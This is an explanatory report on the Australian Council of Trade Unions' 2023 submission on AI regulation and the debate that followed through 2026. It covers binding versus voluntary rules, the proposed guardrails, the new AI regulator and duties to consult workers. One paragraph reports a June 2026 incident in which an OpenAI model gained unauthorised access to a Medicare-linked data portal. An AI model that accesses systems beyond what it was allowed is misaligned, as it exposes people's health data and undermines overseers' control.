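# The ACTU's 2023 submission on AI regulation in Australia, and the debate over its demands

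## The 2023 consultation and what the ACTU asked for

The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) is the national federation to which most Australian unions belong. Pollock (2025), in *Unions want AI rules tightened*, put its reach at almost 2 million workers. In mid-2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR), which leads the federal government's work on safe and responsible AI, asked the public how Australia should govern the technology. In its reply, the ACTU reportedly demanded legally binding rules, compulsory consultation with workers, and protection against AI-driven surveillance and harm to jobs. The debate over those demands was still going in November 2026, when the government promised mandatory AI standards and a regulator to enforce them.

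### What DISR put to the public

Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, released the discussion paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* on 1 June 2023. Some documents cite it by the name of the consultation, "Supporting responsible AI". In his launch statement (*Safe and responsible AI*, Department of Industry, Science and Resources), Husic called the safe use of AI "a balancing act" and spoke of building "trust and public confidence".

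The emphasis on trust had an economic reason. According to DLA Piper's *AI in Australia* (2023), a law firm's briefing from that month, the government thought Australia was slow to take up AI mainly because the public and industry did not trust it. It wanted rules that would raise trust without hindering innovation. A union, by contrast, is concerned first with what happens to the people an employer uses the software on, whether or not adoption goes up.

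Australia had no enforceable law written for AI at the time. It had eight voluntary ethics principles from 2019, plus general laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and copyright that could apply to some uses of AI. DLA Piper saw two weaknesses in relying on general laws. They mostly apply after harm has occurred, and they give someone whose home loan application fails because of an algorithm no legislated right to ask how the bank's system reached its decision, so the applicant may never learn that it discriminated. The firm's example is banking, but a rejected job applicant seems to be in much the same position.

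DISR did not favour any one form of regulation. *An AI balancing act* (Mellis and Thomas 2023) describes how its options ranged from voluntary to regulatory. The binding option was legislation, either a new AI law or amendments to existing ones, with penalties and remedies for breach. The voluntary options were public education and codes of conduct that an industry writes for itself. Many options could be either voluntary or binding. A technical standard is voluntary until Parliament makes compliance compulsory, and an industry code carries penalties once legislation backs it, which lawyers call co-regulation. DISR could also start a measure as guidance and legislate later, as Britain was then planning to do. Mellis and Thomas thought legislation made businesses' obligations clearest, but sacrificed some flexibility and carried some risk that Australia would lose access to AI developed overseas.

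Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap*, another law firm's briefing, lists all 20 of DISR's questions. DISR asked which risks existing regulation failed to cover (question 2) and whether government should ban any high-risk uses (question 10). It also asked about compulsory transparency (question 9). Questions 14 to 20 dealt with a "risk-based approach", meaning heavier duties for uses that could do more harm. In question 20, DISR asked whether this approach should be voluntary or required by regulation, and whether it should apply to developers, who build AI systems, deployers, who use them (an employer that buys rostering software, for example), or both.

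None of the 20 questions mentions workers or employment, because DISR had placed the effects of AI on the labour market and skills outside the paper's scope, along with national security and intellectual property.

Work did get in by a side door, through the draft risk framework attached to the paper. DISR proposed three tiers, which Mellis and Thomas set out with its examples:

| Tier | Impacts | DISR's examples |
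|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor, and limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, general chatbots, AI-enabled business processes |
| Medium | High, ongoing and difficult to reverse | Assessing loan applicants, emergency service chatbots, hiring and evaluating employees |
| High | Very high, and systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots, real-time decisions in self-driving cars |

Software that selects or rates employees therefore fell in the middle tier. The European Union's proposed AI Act listed recruitment systems as high-risk, as the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) later noted. Software that allots shifts is harder to place. It could be classed as a low-risk business process or as a way of managing employees, and each carries different duties. The duties DISR suggested included impact assessments, notices to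 users, a human able to intervene, public explanations of how a system works, staff training and monitoring. Mellis and Thomas's list does not include a duty to consult the workforce before an employer starts using a system.

### Who answered

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) first set a deadline of 26 July but accepted submissions until 4 August, and received 510. It published 448 of them according to the introduction on its *Published responses* page, or 447 according to the counter below it. The rest were submitted privately.

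In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared the Australian consultation with those in the United States and Colombia, and sorted the 447 public responses to the Australian one by type. They counted 161 individuals, 106 firms, 66 think tanks and university or research bodies, 65 non-profits, 30 business or trade associations, 5 government bodies and 14 others. They had no category for unions, so any union that responded was counted in one of these groups. The Australian Government listed "industry and peak bodies" among the groups it had heard from, which may or may not include the ACTU.

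The two counts also differ on the share of submissions from people writing in a personal capacity. The government put it at about 20 per cent, while Aaronson and Moreno put it at 36 per cent. Private submissions cannot explain the gap, because the 161 individuals Aaronson and Moreno counted would still be 32 per cent of all 510 submissions. The most likely explanation is that they and the government classified people differently, perhaps in how they treated academics who wrote in their own names. The figures are a rough guide to who took part.

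Besides taking written submissions, DISR held three ministerial roundtables with 64 participants, a virtual town hall with 345, and eight further roundtables with a combined 140. It did not release the names of those who attended, and Aaronson and Moreno could not identify them. The ACTU may have put its case at one of these events without leaving a public record.

Many of the submitters whose views are on record supported binding rules. The consumer group CHOICE argued in its *Submission to the DISR* that businesses using AI "should not be trusted to regulate themselves" and asked for strong laws and well-resourced regulators. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered automated decisions by government and private enterprise, facial recognition and human rights impact assessments, among other topics. The Australian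 Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which represents employers, instead used its *Response to the ‘Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Australia’* discussion paper to stress keeping Australian rules in line with international ones, so that the sector could keep growing.

Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI all supported a risk-based approach to regulation, according to a sample of submissions reviewed by the law firm HSF Kramer (2023). OpenAI encouraged voluntary commitments for now, but also recommended registration and licensing for future foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run. National Australia Bank wanted new AI law only where existing law left a gap. ADM+S, a publicly funded research centre on automated decision-making, raised the sharpest doubts. It asked who would classify the risk of each system, since some parties gain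 by underestimating it, and it wanted more ways for interest groups to enforce the rules. Unions are obvious candidates to do this, though HSF Kramer's sample does not mention one.

### The missing submission

Web searches have not turned up a copy of the ACTU's submission. If one is public, it is most likely among DISR's published responses or on the ACTU's list of submissions. It could equally be one of the sixty or so that DISR received in private, or the ACTU may have made its points at a roundtable and never lodged a document.

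The submission's date, length, full recommendations and reasoning cannot be established without its text. The only information available is that three demands are attributed to the ACTU. The demand for binding rules would have directly answered DISR's question 20. Surveillance could have gone under question 2, on risks not already covered, or question 10, on bans. Compulsory consultation did not clearly fit any question, and harm to jobs was outside the scope. It is unknown whether the ACTU objected to that exclusion or wrote about jobs anyway.

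The ACTU has since dated the start of its campaign to 2024. In a media release of 10 November 2026, *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, it wrote that unions had been calling for regulatory protections from AI "since 2024". Its assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, gave the same year when quoted in the release. This is a little hard to reconcile with a 2023 submission demanding binding rules, because the ACTU would have every reason to claim the extra year if it had made one.

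Still, it is weak evidence that no submission existed. A media release can leave out earlier work, and a federation can answer a consultation without running a campaign. The ACTU had also given its views on AI to public consultations well before 2024, as the 2019 submission below shows, so it cannot have first spoken up that year. In another 2026 release, *Unions welcome PM’s AI intervention*, the ACTU said unions had called "for years" for coordination of AI policy across government. The campaign proper probably began in 2024. That year the ACTU's Congress adopted a full policy on AI, and the ACTU made the same case during a Senate inquiry, with Mitchell warning of workers "being hired and fired by algorithm".

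### What the ACTU said in 2019 and in 2024

Two ACTU texts, one from before 2023 and one from after, give some idea of the federation's position, but neither can replace the missing document.

The earlier submission is the ACTU's *Responsible Innovation: Whither Workers?*, dated 14 March 2019. It responds to a white paper that had proposed an organisation to oversee the social effects of AI and automation. The ACTU agreed that Australia needed such a body, but called the white paper and its conclusions "fundamentally flawed" because the paper's writers had not considered what the technology would do to workers. The federation wanted seats on the body for itself and the relevant unions. It also wanted the body to plan transitions for workers whose jobs changed or disappeared, and to count the costs of automation as well as the gains. To fund this, it suggested looking at levies on those who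 profited most from more productive capital, citing the restructuring of Australia's wharves as a precedent.

In its summary of the submission, the ACTU mostly asked for a say in decisions about AI and for money to reduce the harm to workers. The summary includes no request for legal limits on how employers may use AI, consultation within individual workplaces, or protection from surveillance.

By 2024 the ACTU was asking for all of these. Its Congress, where member unions settle ACTU policy, covered AI in 78 numbered paragraphs, published as *Artificial Intelligence*. Delegates resolved that government must enforce AI regulation "through legally binding mechanisms, not through voluntary codes". They also addressed the risk-based approach, which had taken up the last third of DISR's questionnaire. They held that the choice between protecting rights and managing risk was a false one, and that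 Australia should start from rights and use risk-based rules to support them.

Congress also called for a National Artificial Intelligence Authority to coordinate policy and resources across government, but the policy gave it no power to issue fines. For enforcement at work, delegates looked mainly to existing laws. They wanted a review of the Fair Work Act, the main federal employment statute, to put beyond doubt that disputes over AI could be arbitrated under it. They also wanted work health and safety law to cover harms such as work intensification and loss of control over one's job. The ACTU's call for a separate regulator "that can enforce significant penalties" came later, and it was making that demand by November 2026.

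Delegates wanted employers to consult workers before making a final decision about new technology, whereas the ACTU later proposed enforceable AI implementation agreements. The delegates also went further in places, claiming a right "to not just be consulted but to participate in decision making" and saying that workers in fields such as medical decision-making should be able to refuse AI completely in the public interest. That is closer to a veto than to consultation, and employers who could accept a duty to consult might well object to it.

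Congress declared that every worker has a right to "work free of surveillance", but it also committed unions to seeking "reasonable limits" on surveillance, which assumes that some will continue. The second looks like the working position, since it is tied to law reform and bargaining. Congress also wanted privacy law to cover employee records, and workers to have a right to an explanation of any decision that affected them. It wanted suppliers of software that led to unfair or discriminatory outcomes to share the liability with employers.

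Delegates accepted that AI would eliminate some jobs, but they wanted it to augment work rather than remove it. Where losses were unavoidable, they asked for compensation, retraining and help finding other work. They cited an estimate that 7.2 million employees, about half the workforce, would need to adapt to generative AI, with 3.3 million having their roles augmented and 3.9 million facing disruption.

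In both its 2019 text and its 2024 policy, the ACTU wanted a national body, a union voice in how Australia governs AI, planned transitions for displaced workers and a share of the gains. To share those gains, delegates in 2024 replaced the levy with a request for government funding and said unions would bargain for "AI productivity clauses", so that pay rose with output.

All three demands attributed to the ACTU in 2023 appear in its 2024 policy, but only the concern about jobs is prominent in the 2019 summary. The ACTU may have already reached its later position by mid-2023, which is plausible given how quickly generative AI had arrived in the preceding months. Or someone summarising its stance later may have mistakenly attributed the 2024 demands to the 2023 consultation. Only checking the submission itself could settle this.

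## Binding rules or voluntary standards

Of the three demands attributed to the ACTU in 2023, the one for binding rules has since made the most progress with the federal government. The government proposed legal duties for high-risk AI in 2024, set them aside in 2025, and in November 2026 promised legislation with a regulator to enforce it. But the new law is aimed at the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The duties announced so far do not appear to cover most employers, because they only buy software.

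### One rejected applicant, four kinds of rule

An employer's CV-screening software might wrongly reject a qualified applicant. Whether the rules are binding or voluntary affects what the employer should have done beforehand and who can act on the mistake afterwards.

| Kind of rule | What the employer or the software vendor must do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | Nothing, though the guidance may advise testing the tool and letting people contest its results | Nobody |
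| Amendment to an existing law | Whatever the amendment adds, such as disclosing that software helps make the decision | The regulator already responsible for that law |
| Framework law | Meet common AI duties, which one Act defines and existing laws then apply | Existing regulators, each in its own field |
| Stand-alone AI Act | Meet those duties directly under the new Act | A new AI regulator, if the Act creates one |

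Some law already applies, whether Parliament chooses binding rules or voluntary standards. If the tool marked the applicant down for her sex, age or race, she could complain under discrimination law. But she would first have to suspect it, and like the loan applicant in DLA Piper's example, she has no general right to ask how the software reached its result. If the tool misread the layout of her CV, the employer has probably broken no law, because employers can reject people for bad reasons that are not prohibited.

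From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act requires organisations covered by the Act to disclose in their privacy policies any use of software to make, or contribute substantially to, decisions with significant effects on people (Neely 2026, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*). Rejecting a job application seems to be such a decision. The rule still applies if a human reviews the software's output. The applicant could therefore learn from the privacy policy that the employer uses such software, but not why she was rejected, and the disclosure would not entitle her to have the decision reconsidered.

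A framework law and a stand-alone Act could impose identical duties and still have quite different effects on a job applicant assessed by an AI hiring tool. Under a framework law, she might take a discrimination complaint to one body and a privacy complaint to another. Each would know its own field, but a simple error by the tool might fall outside both bodies' responsibilities. A single AI regulator under a stand-alone Act could demand the vendor's test results and have the tool fixed for every employer that bought it, though it might know little about hiring. Under either model, she would get compensation only if Parliament provided for it, because fines go to the government.

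### The argument for binding rules

The union case for binding rules rests on four claims: existing law leaves gaps, companies will not reliably restrain themselves, enforceable penalties change what companies do, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Opponents differ over which of these claims they dispute.

*Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) reports evidence that the ACTU's secretary, Melissa Donnelly, gave to Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in November 2026. She said that current workplace rules left staff too exposed to redundancy and monitoring, and did too little to stop companies training AI on their work without proper consent. The Australian Government (2026) had been more positive about existing protections in April, in its response to an earlier Senate inquiry. It listed the laws that already apply to AI, including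 those on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and work health and safety, and wrote that "Australia has strong protections in place to address many risks".

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, made the same objection in an interim report of August 2025. It wanted ministers to pause the proposed guardrails until reviews had shown where existing law fell short, and to write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. On this view, one technology-neutral rule should cover an unfair job rejection, whether AI or a human recruiter is responsible. National Australia Bank made a similar argument in 2023. Ai Group, which represents employers, and the Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology firms, have also generally preferred to work through existing laws.

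A court can question a recruiter about his reasons, but an employer may not know why its software ranked one CV below another. A vendor can also repeat one mistake across hundreds of employers. These are good reasons to change the law, but they support a narrow amendment on explanations roughly as well as they support an AI Act. To justify a single Act, unions also have to show that the same gaps recur in too many laws to fix one at a time. The 2024 Senate committee did recommend dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk AI, as iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* reported.

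In June 2026, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. OpenAI told the government three months later, in an email to a generic public inbox, according to So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*. Donnelly told the committee that the company "could not even be bothered to send an email to the right address". The ACTU later called the breach "ample evidence we can't trust these companies to regulate themselves".

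It is strong evidence about how one AI developer handled one serious incident, but much weaker evidence about an employer with a CV tool, whose incentives are different. Businesses can fairly say that an employer wants to hire good people and will drop software that fails to find them. But employers seldom learn about the good applicants they turned away, so this incentive is weakest for the mistake in the example.

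Penalties change a company's conduct only if it expects someone to notice a breach. Discrimination law already has remedies, but a rejected job applicant may never find out that she could use them. Much of the practical effect of binding rules would therefore come from duties such as keeping records, testing systems before release and letting outsiders inspect them. These duties may matter more than the size of the maximum fine.

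An Australian regulator's reach may also be limited because the largest AI developers are foreign. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supported the government's standards but argued that a regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, according to So. She wanted the country to attract the computing used to train models. The government's plan relies instead on controlling access to the Australian market. According to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, wherever it trains its models. That should work as long as companies would rather comply than lose Australian customers.

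Business groups have pressed hardest on cost. The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, has warned against rules that would slow adoption or deter investment. In 2023 the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry asked for Australian rules to match international ones, which would spare firms from complying twice. The Productivity Commission estimated that AI could add more than $116 billion to the economy over a decade, and feared that heavy regulation would forfeit some of that gain. But the estimate covers what AI as a whole might contribute, and a duty to test hiring software could reduce it by only a tiny amount.

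Unions answer that people will not accept AI without protection. Sally McManus, Donnelly's predecessor as secretary, said in an ACTU media release in July 2026 that Australians distrusted AI because of "the lack of clear benefit for working people". The government has long made a similar argument. When it announced its November standards, it said they would build trust and attract investment, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). But ministers hope that rules will make people comfortable with AI, whereas McManus was complaining that workers had no guarantee of sharing in the earnings from it, which a safety rule alone would not give them.

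### Ten guardrails, and the decision not to legislate them

The government first answered the 2023 consultation in January 2024, with an interim response. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic announced that the government was considering mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, either by changing existing laws or by writing new ones for AI. The guardrails might cover testing, transparency and accountability. Low-risk uses would continue "largely unimpeded".

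This was a partial win for those who had asked for binding rules. The immediate measures were a voluntary safety standard, work on voluntary labelling of AI-generated material, and an expert group to advise on the guardrails. Husic did not mention the ACTU in the announcement. He attributed the demand for stronger guardrails to "Australians" in general, so his statement does not show whether the ACTU's views had any particular weight.

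DISR published the detailed proposals in September 2024. Its ten guardrails would have required organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process
2. manage risks
3. protect their systems and govern the data in them
4. test models and monitor them in use
5. make human control or intervention possible
6. tell people about AI-enabled decisions and AI-generated content
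7. give affected people a way to challenge outcomes
8. share information along the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. undergo assessments to certify compliance.

If the law classed hiring tools as high-risk, the sixth and seventh guardrails would have mattered most to the rejected applicant, because she would have learned that software was involved and had a way to contest the result. Testing under the fourth might have revealed the fault before she applied. None of the ten guardrails would have required employers to consult workers before introducing a system.

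DISR offered three ways to make the guardrails law, matching the legal forms in the table above: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law, or passing an AI Act that covers the whole economy. The Australian Government (2024) gave the public four weeks to respond, until 4 October. Alongside the proposals it released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, whose first nine guardrails closely matched the mandatory ones. The tenth called for engagement with stakeholders instead of certification. Employers could therefore see almost all the duties they might later face, but the standard did not require them to comply.

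In the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the government chose to rely on existing law and did not go ahead with the ten guardrails. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, the part of the plan on regulation, left room to "introduce targeted laws where needed". This approach is closest to DISR's option of amending laws one by one, but it has no common list of duties to add to them.

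The plan also relied on a new AI Safety Institute. Ayres (2025), the industry minister, had announced about a week earlier that the institute would help with technical assessments, work on safety internationally, and publish research. The Australian Government gave it $29.8 million over four years to test frontier models and help ministers and regulators keep the law up to date, but said it "will not be a regulator". If the institute found a dangerous flaw in a model, it would have to rely on another body to compel the company to fix it.

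The ACTU welcomed the plan, although its 2024 policy had rejected voluntary codes. In the ACTU's *AI Plan puts workers at the centre* (2025), Joseph Mitchell praised the commitments to consult workers, train them and make workplace laws "fit for purpose in the AI age". The release did not mention the abandoned guardrails. Mitchell also expected the institute to hold technology companies accountable and ensure that products complied with Australian law "before being placed on the market", but the institute has no power to enforce anything.

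The ACTU's welcome probably reflects unions' priorities. The guardrails applied to AI in general and did not include consultation with the workforce, while in the plan the government at least promised to hear unions' views on workplace law. The welcome may also have been tactical, since praising a government's commitments is one way to hold it to them. Still, the ACTU did not object in its public response when the government turned away from legislating the guardrails, which weakens its later account of a steady campaign since 2024 for legislation and an empowered regulator.

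### The return to legislation in 2026

The government changed course in July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced Australian Standards for AI, which they expected to legislate early in 2027. They also created an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes the office's role as coordinating AI work across government and the design of the standards.

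These standards mostly concerned data centres. Large ones would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their electricity use when the grid needed it, and use water efficiently. The announcement also covered AI training and promised to protect artists and journalists whose work companies might use for it. The ACTU had wanted the government's existing expectations of data centres to become mandatory, and called the change "a win for workers". McManus added that unions did not want to veto technology, "only to veto the harm it could cause".

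The Attorney-General's Department lists a legislated digital duty of care for technology companies and further privacy law reform among the safety priorities that the government then set out. For AI safety at work, however, the government chose a forum of government, employers and unions, led by the employment minister. The forum can agree on a law and recommend it, but it cannot compel employers to act.

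By September, several proposals had been published, but none was in force. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Getting it right* (2026), the consultation paper on the new standards, dealt with large data centres and AI training. According to Neely, it set a threshold of 30 megawatts for data centres and proposed safety conditions, including incident reporting, for training frontier models. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026) sought comments on a draft bill to amend the Privacy Act. The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill on automated decisions, with duties to assess risks and explain outcomes. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill covers only Commonwealth government bodies, so it would not apply to a private employer's CV tool.

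By then the ACTU was asking for more. Donnelly (2026), in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, called for licensing and an effective regulator. Licensing is stricter than a penalty because a company needs permission before it acts, and a regulator can refuse it without waiting for harm. In 2023, OpenAI had also recommended licensing for future foundation models.

In her November evidence, Donnelly asked for a regulator with the power to oversee AI in workplaces and uphold labour protections, Sugue reported. The ACTU also wanted rules in place before the large American developers could train models in Australia, and national investment in domestic AI to reduce the country's reliance on them. Donnelly cited National Australia Bank as an example of secrecy. The bank had just announced 2,500 job cuts, and she said management would not tell the union whether AI was a factor. Its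 chief executive then told the media there was no connection. Her complaint was about what the bank had told its staff, so it holds even if his denial was true, but the case is not evidence that AI caused the job cuts.

Days later, on 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a regulator. The announcement listed six duties for AI companies. They would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, identify and reduce major risks from their models, and report cybersecurity incidents to the government. They would also have to allow independent assessment, publish and maintain safety frameworks, and adapt as rules and technology changed. The regulator could impose heavy penalties, but the announcement did not specify the amounts.

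Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review he commissioned after the Medicare breach. One was to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government may still decide against such penalties.

The ACTU congratulated Albanese on "decisive action", but the regulator he described differs from the one Donnelly had requested. EconoTimes reports that the government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, which excludes ordinary employers and probably most vendors of hiring software. If a vendor built its CV tool on a frontier model, the model's developer would have duties, but they would concern security and major risks. Unless the bill defines major risks broadly enough to include unfair hiring, nobody would have to check whether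 the tool rejects qualified people. The ACTU seemed aware of this gap. In the same release, it cited 850 job cuts at Qantas, announced that day, and said that workers' rights also had to address the "harmful deployment" of AI by large companies.

The regulator does not exist yet, although some early coverage, including So's, described it as already established. On the day of the announcement, EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date for introducing the bill. The joint committee's final report, released later that month, made more than 40 recommendations. It backed an AI safety regulator, but on workplace AI it recommended only that government encourage earlier consultation, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. On 25 November Neely still said the Commonwealth intended to legislate the standards in early 2027, so the modest privacy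 disclosure rule will apply to employers before the standards do.

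## Consulting workers before AI is introduced

In November 2026, the government promised a regulator that would supervise AI developers. Workplace law still mostly governs how employers introduce AI, and it already requires them to consult staff in some circumstances. The ACTU thinks those duties start too late, and since 2025 it has also asked for considerably stronger measures than consultation.

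People use "consultation" loosely, but strictly it means hearing staff out while their views can still change the decision, though the employer may then go ahead over their objections. An employer who only announces a new system has given notice. Under a duty to agree, the employer must wait until the workforce accepts the terms, while a right to refuse lets workers keep the technology out whatever the terms. Much of the dispute between unions and employers arises because one side proposes one of these arrangements and the other responds to a different one.

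### Duties that already exist

Most duties to consult come from modern awards, which set minimum conditions for an industry or occupation, and from enterprise agreements, which an employer makes with its own workforce. The Fair Work Act and work health and safety (WHS) law add others. The Australian Government (2026) listed these duties in its March response to a House of Representatives inquiry into the digital transformation of workplaces. The Minerals Council of Australia's *Proposals to use artificial intelligence as a pretext to expand union control* (2025), a mining industry briefing, explains what triggers the duty to consult over major change.

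| What the employer plans | When the duty starts | What the employer must discuss |
|---|---|---|
| A major change, likely to affect employees significantly | After a "definite decision" to make it | The change, its effects and any alternatives |
| New rosters or hours | Before changing them | The new hours and their effect on staff |
| Dismissing 15 or more people for economic, technological, structural or similar reasons | Before the dismissals | The dismissals, with unions as well as employees |
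| Work or software that may endanger health or safety | When the risk may arise | The risk and how to control it |

The "definite decision" rule goes back to a 1984 test case. According to the Minerals Council, the ACTU asked the Fair Work Commission's predecessor to make employers consult before deciding, and the tribunal rejected this as impractical. Today, an employer can choose an AI system and sign the contract without consulting anyone, but it must still consult staff before deciding who will lose their job. The law firm Cooper Grace Ward (2026) says affected employees need a genuine opportunity to understand the change, object and suggest alternatives before any irreversible decision to dismiss them. An employer does not give a worker that opportunity if it invites her comments after telling her it has already selected her for redundancy.

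An employer that fails to consult may have to pay compensation. In *Orientile v Zhang* (2026), a Full Bench of the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, let stand a finding of unfair dismissal against an employer that had not consulted as its award required. According to Fair Work Mate's summary of the case, the original compensation was $31,652.93, and the employer never explored job sharing or voluntary redundancies. An employer can lose even when it no longer needs the job. HRD's *Owner used ChatGPT to draft redundancy notice and blamed language barrier* describes such a case at a hospitality business. The Commissioner accepted that the business no longer needed the worker's role, but the dismissal was still not a "genuine redundancy" in law because the owner had failed to consult.

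But compensation is available only to workers who have already been dismissed. Workers whose jobs AI has changed but not eliminated must rely on the dispute clause in their award or agreement, and the law on this is unsettled. Parliament of Australia's *Additional challenges*, a chapter of the House inquiry's 2025 report, explains that the employer first decides whether new software affects workers significantly enough to require consultation. Workers who disagree can go to the Commission, which makes the final decision on whether the employer had to consult and whether it did so adequately. The Commission's power to make the employer wait in the meantime depends on the dispute clause.

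Work health and safety (WHS) law can require consultation while an employer is still considering a system, before it has made a definite decision. The risks covered include psychological ones, such as those from intrusive monitoring or a heavier workload. But the law gives workers a say only over health and safety risks, not over redundancies that a safe system could cause.

### Forty-five jobs at the Commonwealth Bank

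In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI "voice bot" had reduced call volumes. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, members told the union that calls were rising. The bank was offering overtime and had team leaders answering phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission because, it says, the bank repeatedly refused to disclose its call volumes.

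The Market Online's *'Not redundant': CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reported that the bank had expected the bot to save 2,000 calls a week. The bank withdrew the cuts in late August, days before a hearing set for the 25th and apparently without any ruling against it. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* quotes the bank as saying that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and reports its admission that the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised and let the staff choose between staying, moving within the bank and leaving with a payout.

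The bank admits the mistake, but only the union claims that it withheld the figures. It is also unclear how much the Commission case contributed to the reversal. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* notes that the announcement coincided with the government's Economic Reform Roundtable, when AI regulation was under discussion and a botched AI redundancy was bad publicity.

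Requiring notice would have changed nothing, because the bank told staff in July that their jobs were going and gave its reason.

A duty to consult before the decision would probably have helped. Staff could have told the bank they were working overtime on calls that had supposedly disappeared before it named 45 jobs to cut. But the bank already had its own call figures, and a manager set on the savings could have listened and gone ahead anyway. The union's demand for the figures, and the prospect of the bank having to defend them before a tribunal, seem at least as important as the chance for workers to speak. The House inquiry heard of a similar problem at an insurer that used AI to change rosters. The insurer did consult, but could not tell union members what data the changes were based on, because it did not understand the system either.

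A duty to agree would have required the bank to get its staff's acceptance before switching on the bot, and they would surely have asked for job guarantees. The duty would have mattered most if calls had fallen by 2,000 a week, as the bank had forecast. The bank could then have consulted staff properly and still cut the jobs, whereas an agreement might have protected them.

A right to refuse could have blocked the bot entirely. But routine bank calls are very different from medical decision-making, the ACTU's example of where the right should apply.

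Employers can fairly say that existing law was enough to get the 45 jobs back, but it took a union willing to litigate, and the staff first spent weeks expecting to lose their jobs.

### From consultation to agreement, and to refusal

On 29 July, during the bank dispute, the ACTU issued a media release, *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (2025). It proposed that employers reach an "AI Implementation Agreement" with their workforce before introducing new AI. Each agreement would include guarantees on job security, skills and retraining, openness about how the employer uses the technology, and protections for privacy and data. A national AI Act and a new National AI Authority would back the agreements, and a regulator would have the resources to support them. Joseph Mitchell added that a company without an agreement should lose eligibility for government contracts and for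 funding such as research and development incentives.

The ACTU described all this as a way to "compel employers to consult", but it goes further than consultation, because employers could not go ahead without an agreement unless somebody else had the power to settle the terms. The ACTU did not say who would settle them if talks failed, who would sign an agreement for a workplace with no union members, or how large a software update would have to be to need one. With an arbitrator and a sensible threshold for updates, the scheme would resemble ordinary enterprise bargaining, but without them the workforce could block a system by not signing.

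The funding penalty would also affect some firms more than others. A defence contractor or a drug company claiming research incentives would have a strong financial reason to reach an agreement, while a restaurant chain with no government work might have none. For firms like the restaurant chain, enforcement would depend on the Act and the regulator.

The right to refuse comes from a different document, the ACTU's 2024 Congress policy. *ACTU Advocates for Workers' Right to Refuse AI Use* (Marin-Guzman, 2025) reported in June 2025 that unions wanted workers to be able to refuse AI "if it's not in the public interest". This is accurate but omits that the policy gives the right to workers only "in some fields", where AI would be inappropriate or carry undue risk. A looser clause calls for removing any barriers to workers "determining how they will interact and work with technology including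 AI". Read alone, that could cover almost any job. Its example is again medical decision-making, so the narrower reading is probably the intended one, but delegates left open who would judge the public interest. The implementation agreements proposed a year later include no right to refuse.

### Whether consultation improves results

Mitchell defended the agreements partly by saying that research shows AI raises productivity when employers involve and protect workers. The government says much the same in its response to the House inquiry, but with more confidence than the research it cites there justifies.

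One of the government's sources is a 2023 OECD paper built on case studies of firms that had introduced AI, which often credited consultation as an important factor in a project's success. Case studies can show how consultation might help, for instance by revealing that a tool does not fit the way people work, but they cannot show how the same project would have gone without it. Firms that consult probably also put more effort into training and testing, and any of these could explain the success. The government also cites a 2025 guide from the University of Technology Sydney for the forecast that organisations that engage workers are more likely to realise AI's productivity gains "over the next decade".

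The Victorian Trades Hall Council, a union body, told the House inquiry about a meta-analysis covering more than 20,000 European managers at firms that used algorithmic management. This is software that takes over tasks such as rostering, monitoring or rating staff. According to the council's summary, the loss of autonomy and variety harmed workers' wellbeing, and this harm possibly outweighed the net efficiency gains. That is a good reason for a firm to find out how a system affects its staff before counting the savings, but the meta-analysis does not measure whether consulting workers first prevents the harm.

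Unions cite Robodebt, the automated scheme that wrongly calculated debts for Australian welfare recipients, as proof that consultation prevents harm. The Community and Public Sector Union told the inquiry that the agency running it did not consult staff because managers thought the automation "not a big deal". When staff raised concerns anyway, managers repeatedly dismissed them. The case is better evidence that front-line staff notice faults early. Managers heard the warnings, so a duty merely to listen might not have prevented the harm.

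The evidence supports consulting workers as a cheap way to catch mistakes, but it does not establish how much consultation affects productivity. It also offers little help in deciding whether employers should have to reach agreement with workers or only consult them.

### The employers' objections

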